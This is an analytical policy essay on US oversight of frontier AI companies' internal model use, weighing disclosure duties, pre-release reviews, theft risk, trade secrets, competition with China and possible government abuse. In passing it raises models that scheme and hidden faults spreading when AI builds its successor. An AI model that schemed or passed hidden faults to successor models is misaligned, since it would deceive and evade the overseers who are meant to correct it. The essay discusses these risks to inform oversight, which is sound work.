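These recommendations are for companies, not legislators. In return for openness, companies might get help with electricity supply or with protecting their data centres. In the most serious cases, an agency could have the power to veto some decisions about internal use. The public would get only an outline of the safeguards, partly so that news of progress did not speed up the race between companies.

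Stix and colleagues point to the rules for new chemicals. A manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical in the United States must show the Environmental Protection Agency that it poses no unreasonable risk. It must also state the largest amount it will make and the most people it will expose. This is a useful precedent, but a chemical, unlike an AI model, stays the same between tests. Toxicologists have also had decades to agree on how to measure harm, while tests for scheming are only a few years old.

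### Has AI sped up AI research?

In remarks published by Encode, an AI advocacy group, Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. The main reason to think so is the automation of AI research and development. If a model helps to build its successor, a hidden fault can spread to later models, and AI can advance faster than the rules, before the company releases any of them.

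Automation appears to be well under way, judging by the companies' own figures. Anthropic, for example, reports an eightfold rise in code per person. The America First Policy Institute notes that OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

But more code does not speed up research by the same proportion. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it eight times as fast. Coding then takes 5% of the original time. The rest of the work, such as choosing experiments, waiting for computers to run them and interpreting the results, still takes 60%, so the project finishes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast.

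Stix and colleagues roughly calculate what a serious acceleration would look like. They assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so a company can train an equally good model with a third of the computing power it needed a year earlier. If AI raised the yearly gain to nine times, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months. By their own formula, this doubles the pace of progress, though they describe it as tripling. If the pace tripled, the yearly gain would be 27 times and a normal year's progress would take four months.

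No published measurement appears to show that AI's help has even doubled the pace of AI progress for a sustained period. This is good evidence that runaway progress has not already begun. It is weaker evidence about the coming year, because outsiders mostly measure models that companies have released or chosen to share, so they would notice an acceleration late. ARI argues that without regular disclosures, only the companies could tell whether safety standards still match the most advanced models.

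The uncertainty is a stronger reason to collect information than to limit research immediately. Some legislators also want the government to have the power to impose limits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, published in early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could not set a sensible limit without first getting figures that only the companies have.

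### Would government copies be easier to steal?

Villasenor (2025), a technology scholar affiliated with the Brookings Institution, told a House Judiciary subcommittee that American AI companies are "ripe targets" for theft of their trade secrets. He was talking about the companies, but a government agency that held copies of their best models would be an obvious target too. If five companies gave the same agency their weights, a single break-in could expose all five.

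The America First Policy Institute argues that defenders need a tool as good as a stolen model. This supports giving copies of unreleased models to agencies that would find and repair security flaws, but not to agencies that only need to know the models exist.

If companies gave the government reports but not access to the model, the risk of theft would be much lower, because someone who stole a report still couldn't run the model. Some risk would remain, because the institute's reporting option covers "model and infrastructure vulnerabilities", and a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help anyone trying to steal the model. Companies could leave those details out of the report and let cleared officials read them on company premises.

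Officials can also test a model without taking a copy, which is safer than having the weights sent to them. Stix and colleagues suggest bringing outside experts to a secure site where they can run tests but can't remove any information. This takes time and travel, and because the company controls the computers, officials would need some way to confirm that they were testing the right model.

### Trade secrets

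Villasenor also argued that debates about AI regulation often pay too little attention to how it could damage companies' trade secrets. A leak from an agency could hurt a company even if no spy was involved. An official might also take a job at a competitor and remember what a report contained.

The risk depends on what the government asks for. A training method may be very useful to a rival, while a test score reveals only what the method achieved. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let officials demand code and training data, which creates much more risk than a quarterly report on how staff use a model. But even a report could show a rival where a company was putting its computing power.

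Confidentiality rules, penalties for leaks and a waiting period before officials join a competitor would answer most of this objection. They would not help a company whose secret had already leaked, so officials should not collect details they have no plan to use.

### Losing ground to China

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objected in May to a reported White House plan to review models before release. It argued that giving the NSA and other agencies first access would effectively make release require the government's approval. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* reported that the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the R Street Institute and other groups similarly opposed the "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" in an early version of New York's law.

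NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, has made the comparison with China most directly. In a statement urging the administration to remove Biden-era rules, its policy director, Patrick Hedger, said that "competition from China is not waiting" while the government clears the way for American firms. In another statement, criticising proposals for the government to take stakes in AI companies, he warned that Washington bureaucracy would stall progress in a global race. Government stakes would be far more intrusive than a duty to report.

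Requiring a company to notify officials about a model burdens it far less than requiring it to delay release. A company can tell officials about a model and carry on using it the same day. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible extension of 30 days. The full 60 days would be about as long as the two-month lead that the America First Policy Institute attributes to undisclosed models.

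Requiring tests before internal use could also slow a company down. If a company updated its internal model every month and each test took a week, staff would spend about a quarter of the year using the older version while the new one was tested. That delay could be reasonable for a model with dangerous new abilities, but not for a minor update.

Critics of release reviews could share Toner's argument that extra barriers to release would do nothing about the risks of internal use, and would lengthen the time when a company has an advanced model that independent experts can't examine. If she is right, Congress could address internal use more directly, and at less cost to American companies, by requiring reports than by delaying launches.

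### Favours and punishments

Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, argues that officials might abuse their influence over AI companies. Because the rules are secret, he says, the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. It could hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Officials might also demand changes to a model's political content before allowing its release.

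These cases are hypothetical, but critics also object to steps the government has already taken. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the government put export controls on Anthropic's models but not on others with similar hacking abilities (EFF). The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* points to the clause in Executive Order 14409 that lets officials help choose trusted partners. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that the order was imperfect but a step in the right direction.

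Conner nevertheless wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

The courts would be most useful against a formal order that lasts. The June export controls ended after 18 days, probably before a court could have made a full ruling. A judge could suspend an order while the case continued, but judges are often reluctant to second-guess the president on national security. Informal pressure is even harder to challenge. When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, there was no order for a court to review.

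Favours are the hardest to detect. If officials reviewed one company's model in five days and its rival's in thirty, both reviews might be legal, and the rival might never learn of the difference. Publishing how long each review took and the reasons for any delay would help, but the agency might have to wait to publish the entry for an undisclosed model, since the entry would reveal that the model existed.

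A congressional override would be difficult to use. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress generally can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote; it has to pass a law, which the president can veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would still need many Republicans. Their new power to issue subpoenas may be a more practical check.

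Requiring companies to report to the government gives officials less opportunity for abuse than a power to block releases, but an official could still pass a report to a colleague who wanted to punish the company. Congress could limit the use of reports to safety and national security and require a record of everyone who reads them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups sent the president a letter asking him to publish the review framework. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but wrote that confidential priority access to models raised serious questions about accountability. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants companies to file confidential reports on their research. That is consistent with asking for the framework to be published, because a company can't check whether officials have treated it fairly unless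 it knows the rules.

### Can agencies use what they receive?

Supporters of oversight raise this problem as often as opponents do. Stix and colleagues warn that a company run largely by AI could make decisions faster than human regulators could investigate them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, said oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

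A small team of experts could read the companies' reports properly and ask questions. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies at first. If all 15 reported every quarter, officials would receive 60 reports a year, or just over one a week.

Testing would take far more people and computers. If each of the 15 companies submitted four models a year and each review took 30 days, the government would have about five reviews under way at any time. Each review would need staff who understood the model, and either secure computers to run it on or access to the company's own.

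Private testers could do part of this work, but Gottheimer says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He also wants more staff and technology for CISA, and Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency. More money for CISA would help hospitals and water systems defend themselves, but it might not provide experts who can judge an AI company's internal tests.

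Gottheimer's bill lets companies deploy a model if the government misses its review deadline, so an understaffed agency can't block a release indefinitely. But a dangerous model could be released because the NSA didn't have time to review it. A reporting duty would fail less visibly, because if nobody read the reports, the public might wrongly assume that officials were monitoring the models.

Hiring more evaluators would also help less if outside researchers couldn't check their methods. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* described CAISI's work as censored after the administration asked it to stop publishing its assessments.

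### What companies have offered without a law

Opponents of a legal duty can point to considerable voluntary cooperation. Google, Microsoft, xAI and other companies had already agreed to give the government early access to their models when more than 60 Trump allies called for compulsory reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. The president later signed the executive order, and companies have since submitted models under it and signed the White House accord.

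Voluntary action can also be faster. The accord's signatories are due to hire outside auditors within about three months of signing. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of it would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the bill's biggest problem.

But the companies' offers mostly concern models they plan to release. The accord also covers training, but its auditors will report to the companies' boards. Even the review of four companies' strongest internal models was conducted by METR rather than a regulator. No public evidence shows that officials knew about OpenAI's prototype or Anthropic's research model before the summer's incidents, although the companies may have briefed them privately.

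The White House task force did not seem content to rely on goodwill. In its October instruction on incidents, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A legal duty would make such a warning enforceable. It would also cover companies that had signed no agreement, and no company could withdraw from it when an answer became embarrassing.

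### Facts and trust

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Regular figures from companies would show whether AI is speeding up their research. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal incidents that the company had not reported to anyone, which would help show how complete voluntary reporting is. The government could hire security experts to attack the systems where it plans to store reports and find out how easily a thief could get in.

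Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Some people may fear that a company will hide a danger to stay ahead of its rivals, while others may fear that officials will use any power over AI companies to reward friends and punish critics. Past conduct gives some support to both fears, but it can't show how a future chief executive or president will behave.

People do not divide neatly by party on this. Steve Bannon and other Trump allies signed the letter calling for compulsory reviews and complained of "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also argues that technology executives can't police themselves. Conner also wants federal rules but doesn't trust this administration to apply them in secret. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the Great American AI Act draft in June, as the Washington Examiner's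 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported.

Someone who trusts neither companies nor officials might prefer to divide the work of oversight. The company would keep the model, an independent auditor would check its records, a civilian agency would read the reports, and a judge would have to approve any order to stop using the model. No single body could easily hide a danger or punish a company. But each extra step would slow the response to an emergency.
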